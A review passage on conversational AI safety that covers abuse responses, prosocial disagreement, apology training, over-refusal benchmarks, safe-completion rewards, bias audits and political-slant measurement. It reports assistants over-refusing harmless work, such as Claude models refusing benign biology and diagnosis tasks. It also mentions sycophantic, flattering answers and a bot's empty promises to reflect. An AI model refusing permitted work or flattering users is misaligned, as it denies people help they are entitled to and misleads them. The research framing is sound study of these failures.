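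Commercial assistants in 2018 seldom gave the most popular reply, a polite refusal. Cortana gave one 17% of the time and Alexa 2%. A model trained on Reddit conversations without abusive words gave replies that could be read as flirting 44% of the time. For example, it asked to hear more when a user said they loved watching porn.

These raters were judging other people's conversations, so their scores do not show how an abusive user would react. Chin, Molefi and Yi studied this more directly in *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020). They had 98 participants insult, threaten or swear at three voice agents: one that avoided the abuse, one that responded with empathy and one that retaliated. Participants felt less angry and more guilty after talking to the empathetic agent. Earlier research had linked such feelings to less aggression. But the participants were volunteers following instructions, and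 someone who chooses to abuse a chatbot may feel no guilt.

### Which replies stop the abuse

A Stanford team tested replies on real users through the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which people talk to university chatbots on Alexa devices. Paranjape, See and colleagues reported a first test in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020). Li and colleagues, from the same team, ran a larger one between May and August 2020 and collected 13,276 conversations with offensive users. The table gives the share of conversations in which the user was offensive again.

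| Reply | First test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Avoidance, with the user's name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Avoidance and a new topic | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Avoidance, name and a new topic | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Empathy and a new topic | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Rebuke and a new topic | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Asking why the user said it | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Asking why, with the user's name | 63.8% | 94.7% |

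Replies that avoided the offensive message, used the user's name and introduced a new topic did best in both tests. Asking users why they sent the message did badly, since many took the question as an invitation to repeat themselves. Adding a new topic made no clear difference in the first test but halved repeat offences in the second, which was larger. The tests used different lists of offensive phrases, though this probably does not explain so large a gap.

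The larger test is more convincing on this point. When the bot did not offer a new topic, users who offended again nearly always did so in their next message. A question about music gives them something else to respond to, which "I'd rather not talk about that" does not. Users who stopped offending after a new topic stayed for another 12 to 16 turns on average, so the bot had not simply driven them away.

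The benefit of addressing users by name is less certain, because the bot could do so only with users who had volunteered their names, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Even when few users repeat an offence, they may not have understood what was wrong. A user who makes a sexual remark and gets a question about music may conclude that the remark was acceptable. Li and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Alexa has a female voice by default, most of the offensive messages were sexual, and a bot that never objects may encourage users to expect the same of women.

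When the bot followed its reply with a new topic, users offended again in 47.1% of conversations after a rebuke and 46.6% after avoidance, a difference that chance can easily explain. The two replies also had similar results in the first test. These results suggest that a bot could object to the remark before changing the subject, with little or no increase in further abuse.

### Abuse during a harmless task

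Present-day assistants often receive abuse from users who also want help. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, scripted conversations in English and Chinese in which a user asks for ordinary help, such as with code or a plan, and becomes more abusive over five turns. They ran 48 of these conversations with each of eight assistants in July 2026, and three language models classified the replies. The table gives results for five assistants at the last turn.

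| Assistant | Ended its help | Stepped back but could resume | Did some work | Objected to the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 15% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 79% | 75% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 92% | 75% |

Claude Fable 5 always said it was still willing to help, but it rarely did any of the work in the same reply. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 usually objected and carried on with the task. Counting refusals alone would miss this difference, which matters to a user who has lost their temper over broken code.

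The figures for stepping back are the least reliable, because the automatic labels matched human ones with an F1 of only about 0.65, compared with 0.84 for ending the help. The script continued regardless of how the assistant replied, so the study does not show which response would have calmed a real user.

### Disagreeing with reasons

Changing the subject is a better response to a lewd remark than to a prejudiced claim or a plan to hurt someone. Chit-chat models often agreed with such messages, and two-stage systems changed the subject with a canned reply. Kim and colleagues created the ProsocialDialog dataset to try to teach models to disagree constructively. It contains 58,137 conversations with a total of 331,362 messages.

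People and a language model wrote the conversations together:

1. The researchers took unethical or prejudiced situations from three existing datasets.
2. GPT-3 turned each situation into an opening message, added a question from a second speaker, and wrote the first speaker's answer.
3. A crowdworker chose or wrote one or two *rules of thumb*, short statements of a social norm such as "You should look out for others."
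4. The worker then wrote a reply that used these rules to guide the first speaker towards better behaviour.
5. GPT-3 continued as the first speaker and a worker replied again, up to six messages in all.

Workers corrected incoherent messages, and three other workers checked each conversation for rude or accusatory replies. Using GPT-3 for the offensive speaker meant that people didn't have to write offensive messages, though they still had to read them. Under instructions that drew on research into persuasion, workers were to ask questions before criticising, show empathy, and suggest something better.

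The safety labels describe what the system should do next. "Casual" means it can chat normally, "needs caution" means it should respond with care, and "needs intervention" means a person should step in, as in a medical emergency. Three annotators labelled each message, and the final scale adds "possibly needs caution" and "probably needs caution" to preserve their disagreements. Kim and colleagues chose labels that describe the system's next action partly because labelling a discussion of a minority as unsafe can stigmatise that minority.

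The model Canary reads a conversation and produces a safety label and relevant rules of thumb. It chose the right label 77.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the classifier from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue after further training on the same data as Canary. A second model, Prost, writes replies. Human judges preferred its replies overall to those of Instruct GPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, in 59% of comparisons and preferred Instruct GPT-3 in 20%. Prost had an advantage because it had trained on conversations from the same collection as the test conversations.

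The ToxiChat threads from Reddit were a fairer test. Classifiers judged how each model responded to them.

| Model | Disagreed | Agreed | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 14.0% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Prost, rule of thumb first | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% |

Prost disagreed far more often when it wrote a rule of thumb before replying, but the classifier also flagged more of its replies. Kim and colleagues think many of these flags were mistakes, because a reply that rejects a slur often repeats some of its words. A builder who chose a model by offensiveness score alone would pick Instruct GPT-3, which hardly ever objects. Its replies were neutral 90% of the time, and a neutral reply to a hateful remark can seem to condone it.

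Canary could also help models not trained on the dataset. When the researchers added its rules to GPT-3's instructions, judges preferred the replies written with the rules two to three times as often as those written without them.

The main difficulty is whose rules the system should apply. Nearly all the workers lived in the United States, and most were white and liberal-leaning. Some users will find a rule such as "It's bad to intentionally disrupt others" obvious, but a striker or protester might reasonably dispute it. Kim and colleagues warn that a bot trained on their data alone could become too negative, so they mixed in ordinary friendly conversations.

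### Accepting a complaint

Sometimes the system itself sends the offensive message and the user objects. Older models often replied in ways that made things worse. After someone complained that it was sexist to say women belong in the kitchen, DialoGPT replied, "It's not sexist if it's true." In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) attribute such replies to the training data, since people online often respond defensively to criticism.

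Researchers took 7,049 excerpts from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue that ended in an unsafe message. One group of crowdworkers wrote complaints about these messages, and another wrote polite replies that accepted the complaints. This produced 7,881 short conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned BlenderBot on a mixture of these conversations and ordinary chat.

The share of complaints that received an apology rose from 19% to about 90%. In 83% of comparisons, judges thought the new model's reply was more likely than the original's to lead to a civil conversation. The new model also beat BlenderBot with a safety classifier in 81% of comparisons, because that system changes the subject, which ignores the complaint. In ordinary conversation, judges found the new model about as engaging as the old one.

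The bot's most common failure was apologising for things it had not done. In one conversation, it correctly said that American women could not vote until 1920. The user replied that this was sexist, meaning the law, but the bot apologised and promised to reflect.

That promise was empty because the system did not learn from the complaint and could repeat the same remark in its next conversation. Ung and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their work as a first step. A plain apology would be more honest than "I will reflect on that", which gives a false impression of the bot's abilities and so fits the later definition of the impostor effect.

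### Measuring over-refusal

Training a system to object or decline can also make it reject messages that need neither. Researchers measure this with harmless requests that look dangerous, as in XSTest. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define two rates:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe reply | harmful request)

They tested 21 open models. The table shows four of them on OR-Bench, a large set of borderline requests.

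| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so how often a model refused harmless requests barely predicted how safe it was. Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata badly on both. A model can therefore be safe without refusing many harmless requests, at least for requests of this kind.

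Some of the refusals would be hurtful. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to give a reply that might seem discriminatory. Identity terms seem to trigger refusals much as they trigger false alarms in toxicity classifiers.

The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) sorts replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. After ordinary safety training, Llama-3.1-8B fully complied with only 30% of the harmless XSTest requests. Training it to take on a role that was both helpful and safe raised the share to 54%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses a stricter test, because some replies that contain no refusal still do not do what the user asked.

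The leading assistants can over-refuse too, and the rate varies greatly by subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the biology requests that the testers had classed as benign, though there were only 12 such requests, each tried five times. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of a test on diagnosing rare diseases, while the three other models tested refused none of it. Claude Fable 5 also refused 80% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, and Fable 5.1 refused 41%.

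These figures seem to conflict with Anthropic's own tests, in which Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless messages, but Anthropic ran those tests without the assistant's additional classifiers. In the diagnosis test, every refused request was blocked before the model wrote anything. *GlobeBench* traces some of its refusals to classifiers for cyberattacks, which can also block ordinary IT work. An assistant whose own refusals are well judged can therefore still frustrate users if a filter outside the model blocks their requests.

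### Giving the safe part of an answer

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to judge the user's intent from the wording of the request, which can be misleading. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting fireworks in two ways. It answered the request that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded suspicious, although a harmful user could have sent either.

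OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, is to judge the reply. The model learns to answer fully, to give only general information that is safe to share, or to decline with a reason and an alternative. During training, one score s measures how well a reply follows the safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

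Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness (h) and 0 for safety (s), so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. Training therefore favours the general answer. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so a refusal that points to a safer option can also score well.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, on subjects including crime, sexual content and hate speech, to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear. On malicious requests, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

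Human reviewers provide better evidence, because they chose for themselves which reply was more helpful. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. According to the automatic grader, the new model did slightly worse than the model trained to refuse on openly malicious requests about illegal acts, although its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful.

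Users also prefer partial answers to flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated replies to requests with a harmless or malicious motive, such as wanting classic jokes for a book or to reuse as insults. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The motive hardly affected the ratings. People liked full compliance best even when their purpose was malicious, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to what an assistant should do.

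These two approaches differ in honesty. The partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested were deliberately vague and gave no indication that anything had been left out. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 said what it would not provide and then offered other help. A user who does not know that an answer is incomplete may rely on it, which could be dangerous if the question is medical.

### When to refuse and when to engage

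Firm refusal is better when a user has clearly said they want to hurt someone. OpenAI's policy requires it after a statement such as "I want to blow up this building", even if the accompanying question would otherwise be acceptable. A short refusal also gives an attacker less to use in a follow-up request than a partial answer would.

A system can refuse without being curt. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal while steering the rest of the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. For example, if someone asks for insults about a colleague, the system could clearly refuse and offer to help draft a complaint.

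Engaging makes more sense when the offensive message is an opinion, or when a frustrated user still has a legitimate request. Refusing to discuss a prejudiced claim leaves it unanswered, and can shut out people who want to talk about their own experience of prejudice. The Alexa experiments suggest that objecting does not provoke more abuse if the system then changes the subject. However, they tested brief rebukes, mostly of sexual remarks. None of these studies measured whether a reasoned reply makes a real user less likely to repeat a prejudiced claim, so for now the case for reasoned disagreement depends mostly on the harm of seeming to agree.

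## Biased replies

A polite reply can still be biased. It may reflect a stereotype, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman. A system may also reply differently depending on who the user seems to be, or favour one side of a disputed political question. A system can avoid one of these faults and still have another. For example, it might describe every group respectfully but give worse help to people who write in a dialect.

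Researchers test for stereotypes by asking a system to describe many groups or characters and comparing the descriptions. Hong and Choi (2025), in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model*, asked for the personality of a person aged 10, 20 and so on up to 90, changing only the age. To test whether a system treats users differently, researchers send it pairs of messages that differ only in a clue to the user's identity. They often test for political slant by asking for opposite sides of the same argument and comparing the answers.

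### Pairs that differ in one word

*Does Gender Matter?* (Liu, Dacon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a chit-chat model. When a user wrote that "he has a really cute laugh and smile", the model replied that he really was the sweetest. When the message said "she" instead of "he", the model replied, "She cute but she is also kinda evil."

One pair proves little, because changing any word could change the reply of a model like this, as Henderson and colleagues found with misspellings. Bias is a difference that remains on average over many pairs. Liu and colleagues call a model fair to groups A and B, on some measure M, if

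average M(replies to messages with A's words) = average M(replies to the same messages with B's words)

M could be 1 when a classifier flags the reply as offensive and 0 when it doesn't. To check whether chance could explain a difference, they calculated

Z = (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n)

where m_A and m_B are the two averages, s_A² and s_B² the variances, and n the number of pairs. If the model were fair, Z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

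The table gives the share of replies that a classifier flagged as offensive for two models trained on Twitter conversations. One model wrote its own replies, and the other picked them from a store of 500,000 tweets. Each comparison used 300,000 pairs.

| Words in the message | Model that writes replies | Model that picks replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 36.8% | 21.1% |
| Female | 40.1% | 23.8% |
| Standard English | 26.1% | 12.4% |
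| African American English | 27.1% | 16.4% |

The second model's replies to male and female words differ by far more than chance would produce (Z = −24.9). But with this many pairs, even a difference of 0.2 percentage points would have been statistically significant, so the size of each gap matters more than its significance.

The tests also differed in that writing "dis" for "this" is a clue to who is writing, while changing "he" to "she" usually changes whom the message is about. The gender figures therefore don't show that women received ruder replies than men, although Liu and colleagues describe them that way. The dialect test was crude too, because it swapped single words, such as "supafly" for "very good", and left out the dialect's grammar. Some of the dialect gap may have come from the classifier, since classifiers often flag African American English as offensive when it isn't, and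 the model may have answered slang with slang.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that writes its own replies. In the first, they added a copy of each relevant training conversation with the gendered or dialect words swapped. This cut the gender gap in offensive replies from 3.3 points to 1.5 and nearly eliminated the dialect gap. Before the change, replies to messages with female words mentioned family 1.6 times as often as replies to messages with male words. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but partly because the model used family words 8 to 12 times less often.

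The second remedy changed how the model represents words. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector. During training, Liu and colleagues added a penalty for any distance between the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she":

loss = ordinary loss + k × (sum of the distances between paired words)

Training lowers the loss by bringing the paired male and female words closer together. The results for male and female words became identical on all five measures that Liu and colleagues report. Apparently the model could no longer distinguish the words, which would also stop it from responding differently to a user's husband and wife when it should. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this method may make replies less varied.

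### Debiased word vectors

Henderson and colleagues tried a milder change to word vectors in 2017. They trained one language model with ordinary vectors and another with vectors that earlier researchers had processed to remove gender bias. They gave each model 50 stereotypically male jobs and 50 stereotypically female ones, and collected 1,000 continuations for each job. The table shows what share of the gendered words in those continuations were male.

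| Jobs | Ordinary vectors | Debiased vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| Stereotypically female | 71.5% | 69.6% |

A few jobs changed a lot; after "the evangelist", for example, the male share fell from 83% to 71%. But the averages barely changed, and the gap between male and female jobs grew slightly, from 3.9 points to 4.8. The models probably learned the associations again from their training text, a standard collection of about a billion words. These were plain language models, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

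### Changing the training conversations

Builders can try to reduce the bias a model learns from text by changing the text. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) did this in *Queens are Powerful too* with LIGHT, a set of conversations that crowdworkers had written for characters in a fantasy game. LIGHT had 1.6 times as many male characters as female ones, and 73% of its gendered words were male. Some of the women were defined mainly by their relation to a man, such as "farmer Bob's wife".

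A chatbot trained on LIGHT exaggerated the dataset's gender imbalance. Where the human writer had used only female words, nearly 78% of the gendered words the chatbot produced were male. One of its replies was "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

Dinan and colleagues tried three remedies, separately and together:

1. Swapping gendered words. A program copied each conversation that contained gendered words and replaced them with their counterparts, such as "grandfather" for "grandmother". This can produce ungrammatical sentences.
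2. Collecting new data. Workers rewrote existing characters as the opposite sex, invented new ones, and wrote 507 new conversations. Even when asked for strong and diverse characters, they invented three times as many men as women, so the researchers discarded the new men.
3. Controlling generation. Each training reply received a label for whether it contained male words, female words, both or neither. The builders could then request one of these when the chatbot replied.

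The combination brought the chatbot's use of gendered words closest to that of the human writers. The share of its replies that a classifier flagged as offensive fell from 14.25% to 10.37%, compared with 13.0% for the human writers. When the researchers requested replies without gendered words, judges found it harder to guess the speaker's gender but found the conversation just as engaging.

The chatbot matched human writers closely partly because the test gave it the label of the person's reply. The label indicated whether to use male or female words, information that a chatbot talking to a real user would not have.

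Counting gendered words is also a weak measure of bias. Liu and colleagues object that it confuses bias with reasonable differences. A conversation about a king, for example, will naturally contain male words. The count can miss sexism too, because a reply telling a queen to stick to her embroidery would improve the balance of male and female words.

### Chatbots with a persona

Developers sometimes give a chatbot an identity. In *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*, Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021) define persona bias as a harmful difference in replies that comes from adopting different demographic identities. They gave BlenderBot and DialoGPT one-line personas, such as "I am a woman", and compared the replies under 17 of these with replies under no persona. The table gives the share of replies that passed each of four tests.

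| A reply passes if it | BlenderBot, no persona | BlenderBot, personas | DialoGPT, no persona | DialoGPT, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is not offensive | 92.7% | 80.8–96.2% | 88.9% | 92.5–96.5% |
| Doesn't react positively to an insult about a group | 75.4% | 75.3–87.6% | 68.9% | 70.6–75.7% |
| Doesn't react negatively to the idea that a group can do a job | 69.3% | 75.4–89.2% | 91.7% | 91.6–94.8% |
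| Uses no "he" or "she" for a worker of unstated gender | 35.9% | 87.3–97.7% | 60.2% | 80.7–93.1% |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that personas generally reduce harm, with by far the largest improvement in the use of pronouns. But 13 of the 17 personas made BlenderBot's replies more offensive, according to the classifier. The persona "I am a Black person" had the worst score, 80.8%. Sheng and colleagues suspect that the classifier was reacting to lines such as "I have many black friends", which may be offensive from a white speaker but not from a Black one.

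Personas may have helped by giving the chatbots something else to talk about. When asked for a chef's name, BlenderBot without a persona said it didn't know "his name". With a persona, it said it didn't know the chef but was not a good cook itself. Sheng and colleagues did not try a neutral persona, such as someone who likes fishing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to demographic identity.

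Later researchers gave ChatGPT personas, but *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?* (2023) criticises one such evaluation for measuring only toxicity. A persona can also lead a chatbot to agree with a prejudiced user or repeat a stereotype in polite language.

### Names and dialect in current models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. One experiment changed only the person's first name in 211 biographies. The other used 35 short texts, each written in both standard American English and African American English with the same content. The African American English versions used the dialect's grammar, unlike Liu and colleagues' word swaps. The table gives the average percentage-point change in "yes" answers.

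| Question | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Aggressive? | +1.2 | – |
| Intelligent? | – | −17.9 |
| Is the tone professional? | – | −77.4 |
| Is the text angry? | – | +15.3 |
| Is the text toxic? | – | +9.1 |

The names in the biographies usually made little difference to the models' ratings. After correction for multiple tests, only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were significant. But the small differences tended to follow stereotypes, and 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive. This is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because the models were probably trained on much of the same text and all rated the same biographies.

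Dialect had a much larger effect than names. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, but they rated writers of African American English as much less hireable. An audit that used only names would have missed this larger bias. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models against discrimination by name, which is easy for an auditor to spot, and have overcorrected. This is a guess, since companies have not described their training.

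Some of the dialect effect may be a reaction to informal writing, since the texts contained "ain't" and endings like "-in'", which many readers would call casual. A comparison with equally casual standard English would have helped separate the effects of dialect and informality. Still, informality is a poor reason to judge a writer less intelligent when the content is the same.

Törnberg measured ratings of texts, not replies to users. The results matter directly to a company that uses an assistant to screen job applications. A separate test would be needed to show whether the same models also give worse answers to people who write in this dialect.

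Both experiments used American identities, and stereotypes differ between countries. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2025) collected more than 30,000 descriptions of 240 Chinese social groups from the models Ernie and Qwen and from Baidu's search suggestions. The models' descriptions were much more varied than the search suggestions. Varied descriptions are less likely to reduce a group to one stereotype, though they can still be negative.

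### Stereotypes about Jews

A model can reproduce a stereotype without writing anything openly offensive. Gilead and Gutman (2026) studied this in *From Myth to Model*, using GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model:

1. The model made up names for Jewish and non-Jewish Americans. There was one man and one woman in each group for every age from 18 to 80, making 252 names.
2. It wrote a biography of about 100 words for each name.
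3. The researchers removed the names and any references to religion.
4. Language models rated each character on psychological and social traits, and so did 378 people, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*.

Raters judged the characters originally given Jewish names to be more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, but less likable. Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) gives two examples, both men aged 52. Zachary Oppenheimer is an ambitious financial analyst who struggles with the personal toll of success. Curtis Stewart enthusiastically brings history to life and supports others. The raters could not see the names, so the difference must have come from the biographies.

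The researchers then asked the models which famous fictional characters fitted the "Jewish" profile. The answers included Michael Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*, and Walter White, the drug maker in *Breaking Bad*. Gilead and Gutman connect these characters with the old antisemitic image of the Jew as a hidden manipulator. Finally, they told three models that they were studying prejudice and asked which social groups people associate with such traits. All three named Jews, but the question strongly invited such an answer.

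The instructions for the biographies may also have encouraged stereotypes. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*, the model had to imagine it was a novelist skilled at choosing names to match character traits. An ordinary request might produce a weaker effect. Even so, the main pattern also appeared with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral. It resembles Törnberg's results for Asian names, which most models associated with more intelligence but less warmth.

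This kind of bias is difficult to filter out because the stereotype becomes visible only when someone compares many biographies. A single biography of an ambitious financial analyst is fine, so there is no reason for a classifier that checks one reply at a time to flag it.

### The same question in English and Persian

The language of a question can also affect the answer. ADL's *Lost in Translation*, published in July 2026, compares answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran. In March 2026, ADL asked each chatbot every question ten times in English and ten times in Persian. ADL reports eight questions and 800 replies, but eight questions would give only 640 replies. Ten would give 800, and one of ADL's tables refers to a "Prompt 10".

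ADL judged every assistant's English answers better overall. For example, one question was whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a term many Persian speakers use as an everyday insult. Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope in English, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. Asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok firmly rejected the idea in English, but in Persian it answered that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense", which leaves room for the claim to be partly true.

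ADL, an advocacy group, chose both the questions and the standard for a good answer. It wrote the questions imagining a user who had already encountered conspiracy theories, and says it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism.

Other differences don't depend on that standard. Some Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical after it had begun. ADL found nearly 300 links in ChatGPT's English answers and none in its Persian ones. One likely explanation is that the assistants searched the web more often for English questions, which would explain both the missing links and the outdated information.

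The size of the gap is unclear because ADL gives examples and general judgements instead of scores. ADL also used Gemini, one of the assistants under test, to translate the Persian answers into English, and a mistranslation could make a firm answer look hesitant, or the reverse. A native speaker checked a random sample of 20 and some important passages.

### Measuring political slant

Political slant is especially hard to measure, because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would look like. It has also become a political issue, with the Trump administration campaigning against what it calls "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). In October and November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method for measuring political slant in their assistants.

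OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. OpenAI's test looks for five faults in a reply:

- dismissing the user's view
- adding to the user's charged language
- expressing political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

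Particle's *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* reports that OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, phrasing each topic from five political perspectives. A language model graded the replies. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reproduces OpenAI's summary of the results. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 had about 30% less bias than earlier models.

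OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use show political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a thousand concerned a disputed political question, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of those replies were biased.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests for opposite sides of an issue. A pair might ask for an essay arguing that the minimum wage should rise and another arguing that it should fall. A grader then judges whether the assistant put as much depth and effort into one as into the other. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic also looks at whether replies acknowledge opposing views and how often the assistant refuses. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* gives some of its results:

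| Assistant | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic used a Claude model as the grader, so a related model was grading Anthropic's own assistant. To check the results, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such a reply as unequal treatment.

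Anthropic also trains Claude for this quality. One trait it rewards is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. The high scores are evidence that this training works on requests like those in the test. They are weaker evidence that it works on angrily phrased questions, where OpenAI found more bias.

### What an unbiased answer would be

Treating both sides equally is only one idea of neutrality. An assistant could write equally good essays for and against a policy and still lean to one side whenever asked to choose. A sycophantic assistant could also look balanced on average across paired requests by telling each user what they already believe.

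Another way to measure bias is to ask users. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which people overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral position that more users trusted. Companies care about these perceptions because people are unlikely to rely on an assistant they consider partisan. But an answer can seem slanted because the facts are unwelcome, and people tend to rate flattering answers highly. An assistant tuned to perceptions alone could learn to avoid accurate statements that annoy people.

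Equal treatment makes sense for a question about values, such as how much a country should tax inheritance. When the evidence favors one answer, as it can when a user asks whether a vaccine causes a particular disease, giving both answers the same space could mislead the user, even if the subject has become political. Many disputes involve both values and evidence. People who argue about immigration disagree about its effects on wages, which researchers can measure, and about how much a country owes to foreigners, which they can't. A single score for even-handedness does not separate these parts.

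Axios notes that Anthropic accepts there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic count different faults, so their figures are not comparable. An assistant that politely refuses to argue for either side would treat both sides the same, but both companies also check for refusals. An assistant that argues well for both sides on request could still lose marks in OpenAI's evaluation if it then said which side it preferred.

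## False statements and unsafe advice as safety failures

A polite, even-handed reply can still be wrong. Researchers disagree about when a wrong answer is also unsafe. The first safety datasets did not address this question, and later work has counted more kinds of error as safety failures.

### How safety schemes classify falsehood

Early datasets such as ToxiChat had only two labels, offensive and safe, so a polite but false statement counted as safe. Baheti and colleagues, who built ToxiChat, acknowledged that a comment they labelled safe could still be misleading.

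Dinan and colleagues included some falsehoods in their 2021 scheme under the impostor effect, which covers unsafe advice in situations where errors can injure someone. Their examples include requests for medical advice, emergencies such as fires and crimes, and users who say they intend to harm themselves. They also noted that harm from the impostor effect is often objectively measurable, whereas offensiveness can depend on the audience. In *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, Sarkar, Gaur and colleagues (2023) applied the scheme to mental-health chatbots and proposed using clinical guidelines to limit what these chatbots can tell users.

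Deng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Recent Advances towards Safe, Responsible, and Moral Dialogue Systems*, grouped misleading information with leaks of private data in a separate category. Their coverage of misleading information is narrower than the name suggests, since they discuss only bad advice on mental health, medicine and law, and unsuitable opinions on politics and religion. Medical claims are hard to label without a doctor. In one of their examples, a chatbot says that pneumonia can cause blood in the urine through an immune reaction that may be fatal. They call this misleading, but an infection such as pneumonia can, in rare cases, set off an immune reaction that inflames the kidneys and causes blood in the urine.

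The table shows how five schemes would treat two errors, a wrong date for a battle and a wrong dose of a medicine.

| Scheme | Wrong date | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiChat, 2021 | Safe | Safe |
| Dinan and colleagues, 2021 | Not covered | Impostor effect |
| DiaSafety, 2021 | Not covered | Unauthorized expertise |
| Deng and colleagues, 2023 | Unclear | Misleading information |
| *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, 2025 | Incorrect information | Incorrect information |

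DiaSafety differs from the others because its category depends on whether the system is qualified to give advice, so a reply that gives the right dose of a drug would get the same label as one that gives the wrong dose.

### Whether falsehood belongs under safety

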